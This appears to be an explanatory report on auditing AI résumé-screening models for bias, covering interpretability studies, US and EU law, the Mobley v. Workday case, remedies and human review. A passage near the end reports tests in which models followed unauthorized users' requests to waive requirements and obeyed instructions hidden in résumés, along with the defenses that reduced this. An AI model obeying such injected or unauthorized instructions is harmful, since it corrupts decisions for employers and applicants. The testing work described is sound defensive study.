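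Finding a feature labeled with a concept wouldn't prove that the feature represents that concept. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) examined features that seemed to distinguish moral from neutral prompts and found that most mainly detected the word "morally" or "ethically" at the end of the prompt. A feature labeled "race" in a hiring model could similarly be detecting a handful of names.

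Karvonen and Marks tried to predict from features which models would become biased under realistic prompts. Models seemed to develop larger gaps when more of the features that most influenced their decisions were race and gender features. But they had few models and many ways to run the analysis, so they drew no firm conclusion. A vendor's report that it found no race feature is therefore poor evidence that race doesn't affect the scores.

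### Should a suppressed association count against a fair system?

Suppose the accounting screener passes a large matched-application test, but its activations associate women with less expertise. People who care mainly about decisions can reasonably say that the employer has done nothing wrong, because an association that never changes a decision doesn't harm any applicant. Similarly, employers don't disqualify human recruiters for knowing a stereotype if they don't act on it.

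Information about race and sex also has legitimate uses, such as recognizing discrimination in a text. Tripathy and Buckmann leave open whether developers should remove this information, since doing so might make the model worse at other tasks.

Representing race less might increase a model's bias. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, asked Llama 3 70B to match the words "black" and "white" with words such as "wallet" and "revolver". Post-training increased how often the model matched "black" with the negative, guilty or weapon-related word from 64% to 91%. Activations in a smaller version of the model suggested that post-training had led it to represent the two words as colors instead of races. Replacing those activations with ones from an explicit mention of race reduced biased answers from 97% to 71%. Sun and colleagues suggest that the model's safeguards engage only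 when it represents the words as referring to race.

That experiment has limited relevance to hiring, because linking the color black with bad things isn't clearly a judgment about Black people. Names are also the more common signal of race on a résumé. When the researchers used names typical of each race, the share of biased answers after post-training was 38.5%, below the 50% that random matching would give.

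The best argument for examining a model's activations is that no test covers every situation. The models Karvonen and Marks tested showed almost no gap between groups of applicants until the prompt included details about a company. An employer that tested only the simpler prompt would have approved a system that later favored some applicants by 11 points. Examining the activations would have been valuable if they had revealed this bias beforehand.

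So far, there is little evidence that examining a hiring model's internal signals reveals bias that tests of its behavior miss. Fuentes and Mueller argue that tests of behavior underestimate bias. When users who asked career questions stated their race or gender, the models' internal expertise scores changed, but the reading level of the answers mostly didn't. Their evidence from hiring is weaker. The main text says that internal signals differed between demographic groups, but the appendix reports no significant differences in expertise scores or hiring rates. For Gemma-2-2B, the average expertise scores of the four groups ranged only from 34.9 to 35.1. The experiment doesn't establish that the model's decisions were equal either, because with 111 résumés per group, each hiring rate has a margin of error of about nine percentage points.

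A suppressed association matters more if another part of the system uses the model's internal activations directly. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) studied models that process both images and text, and found internal associations between gender and occupation that the later layers dampened. A vendor might rank applicants using activations from a middle layer as an embedding. The ranking would bypass whatever the later layers do to keep the decisions equal, so an audit of the model's written answers could miss any bias in the ranking.

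On balance, a suppressed association is a weak reason to reject a system that has passed a large, realistic test with many borderline applicants, but a better reason to repeat the test when the prompt, the job posting or the model version changes. Wang and colleagues found that post-training can shift how a model represents gender, race and disability, so an examination of one version may not apply to the next.

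### Who can use these methods

All three methods require access to the model's weights, so Karvonen and Marks could apply their edit only to the four open-weight models. The commercial models also showed gaps. An employer that rents a commercial model can ask the vendor to run the same experiment on the employer's own prompts.

The edit also assumes two groups, so a midpoint between Black and White averages may not be neutral for Asian or Latino applicants, whose activations could differ along other directions. Nguyen and Tan's method handles four groups, but it needed a quarter of Gemma's dimensions. Disability would be harder still because it covers very different conditions. Karvonen and Marks didn't test disability, age or combinations of race and gender.

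### Has anyone found a norm inside a model?

A model can treat applicants equally without applying a rule of equal treatment. Finding a direction in its internal activations that represents race doesn't show whether it applies such a rule.

The closest attempt to find such a rule is *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026), which looked for neurons (the individual units of a network) associated with two ideas of fairness. Formal equality means treating groups the same, and difference awareness means recognizing when groups should be treated differently. Disabling the formal-equality neurons lowered the models' scores by an average of 35% on scenarios that called for equal treatment. Disabling the difference-awareness neurons lowered scores by 17% on scenarios that called for different treatment. Disabling the same number of random neurons lowered scores much less.

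This is good evidence that particular neurons help models answer questions about fairness. It doesn't show that the same neurons have any role when a model scores a résumé without being asked about fairness.

Studies of morality in general have similar limits. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) found internal directions for several kinds of moral concern, and steering along them changed the models' moral judgments. Liga and colleagues tested whether models use separate components for moral judgment. They used pairs of phrases that differed in a moral standard, such as honesty, or in another standard, such as manners or prudence. In all 14 models, the same components contributed about equally to both kinds of judgment. Those models appear to use general components for judging things as better or worse, so they may not represent a hiring norm in a separate location.

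Another approach starts from a norm and changes the model to fit it. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) proposes this for counterfactual fairness, the requirement that a decision would be the same if the applicant belonged to a different group. Because people supply the norm, a successful edit wouldn't show that the model already had it.

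None of these studies finds an ethical norm inside a model and shows that hiring decisions depend on it. To do that, researchers would need to find a component whose removal makes a screener treat equally qualified applicants unequally, even though the screener still ranks better qualifications above worse ones. The effect would also have to appear with signals the researchers didn't use to find the component. If they used names, for example, removing the component should also change how the screener treats the treasurer of a Black accounting students' association.

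## Judging a detected factor and deciding what to change

Suppose the checks described so far show that the accounting screener adds five points for a degree from one of 20 prestigious colleges. The employer now has to decide whether to keep that bonus. The tests can't settle this, because they show what affects the scores and not whether the employer has a good reason for it. It helps to take four questions in order:

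1. Is the factor related to the job?
2. What evidence shows that it predicts performance?
3. Would another method choose equally good people with less disparity?
4. Is the proposed remedy itself lawful?

Some factors fail at the first question. If a woman's name lowers the score, the employer can go straight to the remedy without studying how well women perform, because US law forbids judging an applicant by the average for her sex, even when that average is accurate. The employer needs to ask all four questions about a college, a career gap or a certificate.

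### Evidence that a factor predicts performance

Brian Patterson of the law firm Bracewell (2025) argued that an AI tool is a selection tool, which the employer must validate, if it screens, ranks or recommends anyone. A checker can test for bias by swapping names on applications, without seeing inside the model, so Patterson was too pessimistic in calling the required bias testing "nearly impossible" for most AI tools because they are black boxes. Validation is harder because it requires information about how well people do the job.

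One kind of evidence for a criterion is that it is a sample of the work. Junior accountants reconcile accounts every week, so experts can judge the relevance of a reconciliation exercise by comparing it with the job. Attending a particular college isn't part of the work, so the employer can defend that criterion only by showing that people who meet it go on to perform better.

Records of past hires tend to understate such a relationship, because the employer never sees how low scorers would have performed. Let r be the correlation between scores and later performance among the people hired, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Let u be the spread of scores among all applicants divided by the spread among those hired. If the employer chose people by these scores, a standard correction estimates the correlation among all applicants:

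corrected r = u × r / √(1 + r²(u² − 1))

If r is 0.2 and applicants' scores vary twice as much as those of the people hired, the corrected figure is 0.38. The formula assumes that the relationship is the same at every score level, which nobody can check without trying out some low scorers. It also can't correct for bad ratings. If managers give graduates of their own colleges generous ratings, attending those colleges will seem to predict performance.

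### A preference for prestigious colleges

In this invented example, the employer compares three versions of its screener on 600 applicants, 400 White and 200 Black. The first version keeps the bonus. The second drops it. The third drops it and adds points for a supervised 40-minute exercise in reconciling accounts. Each version would advance 120 people.

The employer offers a paid half-day trial to all 170 applicants whom at least one version would advance. The accountants who grade the trial don't know the applicants' colleges or scores.

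| Version | White applicants advanced | Black applicants advanced | Impact ratio | Advanced applicants who passed the trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| College bonus | 96 of 400 (24%) | 24 of 200 (12%) | 0.50 | 78 of 120 (65%) |
| No bonus | 88 of 400 (22%) | 32 of 200 (16%) | 0.73 | 76 of 120 (63%) |
| Exercise instead of bonus | 84 of 400 (21%) | 36 of 200 (18%) | 0.86 | 90 of 120 (75%) |

Dropping the bonus raises the impact ratio from 0.50 to 0.73 and results in two fewer successful candidates, though that loss is uncertain. The first two versions agree on 105 people, so the comparison depends on the 15 people that each version would advance and the other would not. Nine of the 15 who needed the bonus passed the trial, compared with seven of the 15 who would replace them. A difference of that size would often occur by chance (z = 0.7). A sample this small can't rule out a modest benefit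 from the college, but the employer has very little evidence of one to weigh against the effect on Black applicants.

The exercise does better on both measures. The exercise and bonus versions agree on 80 people. Of the 40 whom only the exercise version would advance, 32 passed, compared with 20 of the 40 whom only the bonus version would advance (z = 2.8). Some of that advantage may be due to the similarity between the exercise and the trial, so the employer should repeat the comparison once it knows how the new accountants performed in their first year. The exercise also takes up applicants' time, and some disabled applicants will need adjustments. If it were unsupervised, the results would partly depend on who had used a chatbot.

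A ratio of 0.86 is still below 0.9, the threshold at which the employer's specification requires a review of its criteria. The remaining gap could easily be due to chance (z = 0.9), so the sensible next step is to collect another round of data.

### Two legal tests

In a disparate treatment claim, an applicant has to show that the employer treated people differently because of a protected attribute. The evidence may be a remark, a comparison with similar applicants, or statistics. This test is hard to apply to a preference that a language model picked up in training, since the employer may not have intended it. But if the employer has measured the preference and keeps using the system, a court could treat that as evidence of intent.

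Disparate impact doesn't require intent. *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026) describes the established test under Title VII. Applicants first show that a specific practice causes a significant statistical disparity. The employer can respond that the practice serves a legitimate business purpose, though the statute is more demanding and requires the practice to be "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". Even then, applicants can win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative exists.

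The comparison in the table would support the first step, because the first two versions differ only in the bonus. The employer would struggle at the second step, because chance could explain the two extra passes. If the employer succeeded at that step, the applicants could point to the exercise.

The Justice Department's June 2026 opinion on disparate impact would make all three steps easier for employers. According to Knappenberger, it treats selection procedures as presumptively job-related, so that only irrational or arbitrary ones could create liability. Applicants would have to show that the practice itself, rather than an outside factor, caused the disparity. Any alternative they proposed would have to serve the employer's purpose equally well.

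The college bonus might be acceptable under that reading, since attending a selective college is at least plausibly linked to ability. The employer would still have a good reason to drop the bonus, because the exercise is a better way to find good accountants.

### Remedies that are themselves unlawful

Since 1991, Title VII has prohibited employers from adjusting scores, using different cut-offs, or otherwise altering the results of employment tests on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. An employer that finds a racial gap therefore may not add three points to every Black applicant's score or use a lower cut-off for Black applicants. The rule applies whichever group would benefit.

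Discarding results can be unlawful too. The city of New Haven threw out a promotion exam for firefighters after White candidates did much better than minority candidates. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, because the city lacked strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. Changing a criterion for everyone in future rounds is therefore much safer than rescoring people who have already applied.

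The rules for disability are different because employers must make reasonable accommodations. Giving a disabled applicant more time for the exercise can therefore be a legal duty.

Editing a model's activations is harder to classify. The edit described in the previous section moves every application to the same neutral point along a race direction, so it doesn't set a separate standard for any group. But how far an application moves depends on the signs of race in it. Whether that counts as altering test results because of race remains unsettled.

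### The rules in December 2026

President Trump signed an executive order on April 23, 2025 directing the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. The EEOC also deleted its guidance on how AI selection tools can cause disparate impact. Neither the order nor the June 2026 opinion amends Title VII, so courts will decide whether the opinion's reading of the statute is right.

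Several states have moved in the other direction. Since October 2025, California regulations have explicitly applied the state's anti-discrimination law to automated hiring. Employers must keep the related data for four years. The regulations also make an employer's bias testing and its response to the results relevant to a claim, so if an employer finds a gap and does nothing, that can be used as evidence against it.

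Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against protected groups, or from using zip codes as proxies for them. Employers must also give notice that they use AI. Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 but later postponed it, so employers there should check the current text rather than summaries of the original.

Connecticut's SB 5 took effect on October 1, 2026. It bars employers from using AI as a defense against discrimination claims, according to Mills (2026), *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*. If that description is right, an employer could still defend the college bonus with evidence about job performance, but not by saying that the software chose it.

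The EU's AI Act classifies software that filters applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Vendors will have to manage known risks, examine training data for bias, keep technical documentation and design the system for human oversight. Employers will have to assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works, keep its logs for at least six months and tell applicants that they use it. These duties take effect for hiring systems on December 2, 2027. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, postponed them from August 2026.

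The delay doesn't suspend the EU's older equality laws. Under those laws, an employer may use a neutral practice that disadvantages a protected group only if the practice is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim.

### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, alleges that employers that screen applicants with Workday's AI tools turned him down for more than 100 jobs. In February 2023 he sued Workday, not the employers. *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), from Dayton's BIN 1340, relays Reuters reporting on the history of the case. Other applicants have since joined the suit, and the plaintiffs now allege that the tools disproportionately harm Black applicants, women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. Workday denies this.

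Mobley's argument depends on proxies. According to the law firm Fisher Phillips, he alleges that the software could identify his race from his historically Black college, his age from his graduation year, and his mental disabilities from personality tests. These signals make it possible for a tool to discriminate, but they don't show that it did, or in which direction. Mobley's college was Morehouse, and the language models in Karvonen and Marks's experiment favored Morehouse alumni.

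The court dismissed the first complaint in January 2024, partly because it was unclear "what or whose specific use of the tools is allegedly discriminatory" (order quoted in Law and the Workplace, 2024). After Mobley amended the complaint, the court rejected the intentional discrimination claims but let the disparate impact claims proceed. The law firm Akin Gump explains that the court accepted Workday could be the employers' agent because the employers had plausibly delegated to it the work of rejecting and advancing candidates. *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings* (Strydom, 2026) says this theory covers what Workday's own AI does, but not screening on criteria that an employer chose.

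In May 2025, Judge Rita Lin allowed the age claim to go forward as a collective action, which other applicants aged 40 and over can join. This stage requires little evidence, but the court examines the case much more closely if the defendant later asks it to break up the collective (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). More than 15,000 people have joined.

The next major ruling came on June 22, 2026. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, report four decisions:

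- The claims under California law can proceed even for applicants who live elsewhere, because the plaintiffs allege that Workday designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters.
- One plaintiff can pursue a claim that the tools penalize signs of illness, such as medical leave or patterns that fit treatment and recovery.
- Another plaintiff can't add a claim of discrimination against Asian Americans, because the court had not given permission for it.
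- For the same reason, the plaintiffs can't argue that Workday is liable as an employer because it uses the tools in its own hiring.

These decisions concern which claims the plaintiffs may bring, and the court has not yet decided whether the tools discriminate. In July it also refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling that job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under federal age discrimination law, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

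The plaintiffs asked on September 14 to turn the case into a class action. Workday replied on November 10 with two filings, which Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes. The first opposes classes that would "sweep in millions of applicants" to hundreds of employers over six years. Workday argues that two different companies built the three disputed features, that each customer decides whether to switch them on, and that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject. The second asks the court to break up the age collective. Judge Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

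### Proving that a tool scored a particular person

To belong to the age collective, an applicant must show that Workday's AI features "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" them. Workday argues that for the overwhelming majority of the 15,000 there is "no evidence" of this. The plaintiffs would ideally establish five things about each application:

1. The employer had switched on one of the disputed features for that job.
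2. The feature produced a score for this applicant.
3. A recruiter or an automatic rule used the score.
4. The score would have been higher without the protected attribute or its proxy.
5. The higher score would have changed the outcome.

An applicant sees none of this. HR Dive reports that Mobley inferred software had rejected him because the rejections often came immediately or in the middle of the night. That inference is reasonable, but the timing doesn't show which software rejected him. A 2 a.m. rejection can come from the employer's own yes-or-no question as easily as from an AI score, and the agency theory covers only rejections based on the AI score.

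A long run of rejections is weak evidence without a comparison. The plaintiffs cite testimony that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about one for every 13 applications. Some applicants will do far worse than average for reasons unrelated to age or race.

Workday notes that the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence about the tools' effect, because people join such a case after employers reject them. Their declarations would describe rejections at both groups of employers even if the tools made rejection more likely. A proper comparison would use all applicants and calculate how often older and younger people advanced at employers with and without the feature.

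Nobody in the case has been able to make that comparison for age. Workday points out that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age because the data the plaintiffs obtained doesn't include it. In a discovery order of May 29, 2026, the court refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, since Workday has no right to obtain it on demand. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data* that some of the customers had told the plaintiffs to get the data from Workday.

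The same order let Workday keep its own bias tests confidential because its lawyers had selected the data for them and their purpose was legal advice. Workday did not waive this protection by publicly mentioning that the tests exist. It told HR Dive that it rigorously tests its products to confirm that they do not harm protected groups, but outsiders can't check this claim against the tests. The law firm that employs Maatman and colleagues recommends that other companies also run bias tests under their lawyers' direction. An employer that follows this advice generally can't rely on a test in court while refusing to disclose it.

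In another lawsuit, applicants are suing Eightfold, the vendor whose own model comparison appeared earlier, under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. They claim that Eightfold should have let applicants see and correct the information it held about them, as credit agencies must (Fortune, 2026). If they win, future applicants could at least find out whether a tool had a file on them.

An employer can avoid most of these problems by recording, for every application, which features were turned on, the model version, the score, the cut-off, and what the recruiter did. The log can help a rejected applicant prove a claim. It can also show that a feature was turned off, whereas Workday now has to argue this from an absence of evidence.

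### Comparing the remedies

Once the employer knows that a factor has to go, it can remove it in several ways.

| Remedy | When it works best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Drop a field | One field contains the factor and adds little else | Other fields may carry the same information |
| Change the prompt | The prompt itself asks for the factor | A prohibition may not work |
| Retrain the model | The vendor can get better labels | The model may relearn the preference from old labels |
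| Change the cut-off | The employer can interview more people | The scores stay as they were |
| Edit the activations | The vendor or employer has the model's weights | The edit may fail in a new format, and its legal status is unclear |
| Add human review | Reviewers have time and authority | Reviewers may follow the score |

For the college bonus, the employer would start by deleting the field with the college's name. This is easy, but an alumni association or a well-known campus newspaper may still reveal the college, so the employer should rerun its test with those details included.

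If the prompt tells the model to prefer graduates of leading universities, deleting that instruction removes a cause of the preference. Adding an instruction to ignore universities is less reliable, since anti-bias instructions can fail in realistic prompts.

Retraining helps only if the new labels are better than the old ones. A model trained on the choices of recruiters who favored prestigious colleges can reproduce that preference through internships and hobbies. Labels based on the reconciliation exercise would contain less of that preference for the model to learn.

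Lowering the cut-off for everyone is lawful, but it can make a system look fairer than it is. Suppose White applicants average 52 points and Black applicants 49, both with a standard deviation of 10 on a bell-shaped curve. At a cut-off of 60, 21.2% of White applicants and 13.6% of Black applicants advance, a ratio of 0.64. At a cut-off of 50, 57.9% and 46.0% advance, a ratio of 0.79. The ratio has improved although the scores haven't changed, and the gap between the groups has grown from 7.6 to 11.9 percentage points. More people from both groups get an interview, which is a benefit if the interviews are fair.

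### Human review

Employers often answer concerns about a biased score by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested how much protection this gives. The researchers had 528 people screen résumés for 16 occupations, and controlled the racial preferences of a simulated AI that made recommendations. Without recommendations, or with unbiased ones, participants chose candidates of each race at equal rates. When the AI favored one group, participants favored it too, up to 90% of the time.

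The 90% is the highest figure, not the average, and people screening résumés for an experiment have less at stake than an employer's own recruiters. But participants had no racial preference on average without a biased AI recommendation, which is strong evidence that human reviewers don't automatically correct one. Taking a test of unconscious associations first made participants 13% more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit stereotypes about race and status, which helps somewhat, but a biased recommendation can have a much larger effect.

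Review is more likely to work if the reviewer forms a judgment before seeing the score. Roy and colleagues add that reviewers need the original evidence, a defined task and the authority to correct what they find. A defined task might be to check that an applicant lacks a certificate, which a reviewer can do properly in a minute. Asking the reviewer to "confirm the recommendation" instead encourages them to agree with it.

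The employer can test whether its reviewers catch the system's mistakes. It could invent 50 applications whose quality is clear, reverse the system's recommendations on them, mix them in with real ones, and count how many errors the reviewers catch. If they catch only 10, most of the system's mistakes get past them, and the employer shouldn't describe human review as a safeguard.

### An even-handed system that selects badly

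Removing an unfair factor doesn't make a system's scores accurate. The models that Roy and colleagues tested showed little bias based on applicants' names but made serious errors about qualifications. In one test, the researchers deleted evidence of required qualifications from résumés and had each model mark the qualifications as present, absent or unclear. The share of deletions that the models detected ranged from 26% for MiniMax-M3 to 87% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

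The answer format also affected the results. When the researchers removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé, MiniMax-M3's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5. When it had to answer yes or no instead, it shortlisted both versions every time. In side-by-side comparisons, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Nemotron-3-Ultra chose the stronger résumé less than half the time when it came first.

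Roy and colleagues also looked for the score that best separated each model's "shortlist" answers from its "reject" answers. It was 53 for MiniMax-M3 and 73 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. An employer that switches models but keeps a cut-off of 60 may therefore change its hiring standard without meaning to.

The average result for names didn't guarantee equal treatment of individuals either. GPT-OSS-120B scored the same résumé, with two qualifications removed, at 55 points under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy. Nadar is a surname from a group that India's constitution protects. The researchers picked out such examples afterward, and in some the name from the protected group scored higher, so they are better evidence of unstable scores than of caste bias.

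A careful remedy also does little good if anyone can override it. When the prompt contained only the hiring rule, the models complied with 65% of requests from an unauthorized user to waive a requirement and shortlist someone. Restricting who could change the rules cut this to 6%, and marking the user's words as a request reduced it to about 1%. Applicants can also try to override the rules by hiding instructions in a résumé. Roy and colleagues report that such instructions succeeded about 96% of the time without protection and less than 6% with it, although Nemotron-3-Ultra kept following them under one defense that worked for other models.

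In all 93 cases where an attempt like this reversed the decision, it also introduced a fault into the model's justification, such as recording a missing qualification as present. The employer's records should therefore separate "has the certificate" from "a manager waived the certificate", so that a later audit doesn't count the waiver as evidence of a qualification.

The experiment used invented résumés for jobs in India, so its error rates may not apply to the accounting job. It also can't show whether the people with higher scores would have done better work. Its results still give an employer good reason to test accuracy and overrides on its own system before deciding that a small callback gap makes the system acceptable to use.

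### The written finding and the next test

A written finding should let someone who disagrees with the decision check how the employer reached it. For the college bonus, it would contain:

- the configuration tested, including the model version, prompt, posting, parser, features switched on and cut-off
- the norm and the tolerance, who chose them, and whether they did so before seeing the results
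- the size of the effect with its range, the number of comparisons, and the applicants and signals that the test left out
- the evidence that the college predicts performance, including the small sample and the similarity between the exercise and the trial
- each alternative the employer considered, with its impact ratio, its predictive value and its cost
- the decision, the person responsible for it, and the legal advice on the remedy
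- the results of repeating the tests after the change

The wording should stay close to the evidence. The employer can defend the claim that "in this round, the bonus lowered the impact ratio from 0.73 to 0.50, with no detectable gain in trial results." "The system is biased" and "the system is now fair" both go beyond what the employer measured.

The system should be retested after any change to the model, prompt, answer format, screening rules or permissions, because, as Roy and colleagues argue, each can alter the behavior that justified using it. It should also be retested after a new job posting, a new parser, a marked change in who applies, or a complaint about something the earlier tests didn't cover.

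Vendors sometimes update a model without telling their customers. To detect this, the employer can score the same 500 applications every week. If about 2% of decisions normally change between runs, roughly 10 will differ from the reference run, and chance will rarely produce 20 or more. If 20 or more do change, the employer has good reason to ask the vendor what it altered and to run the full test again.
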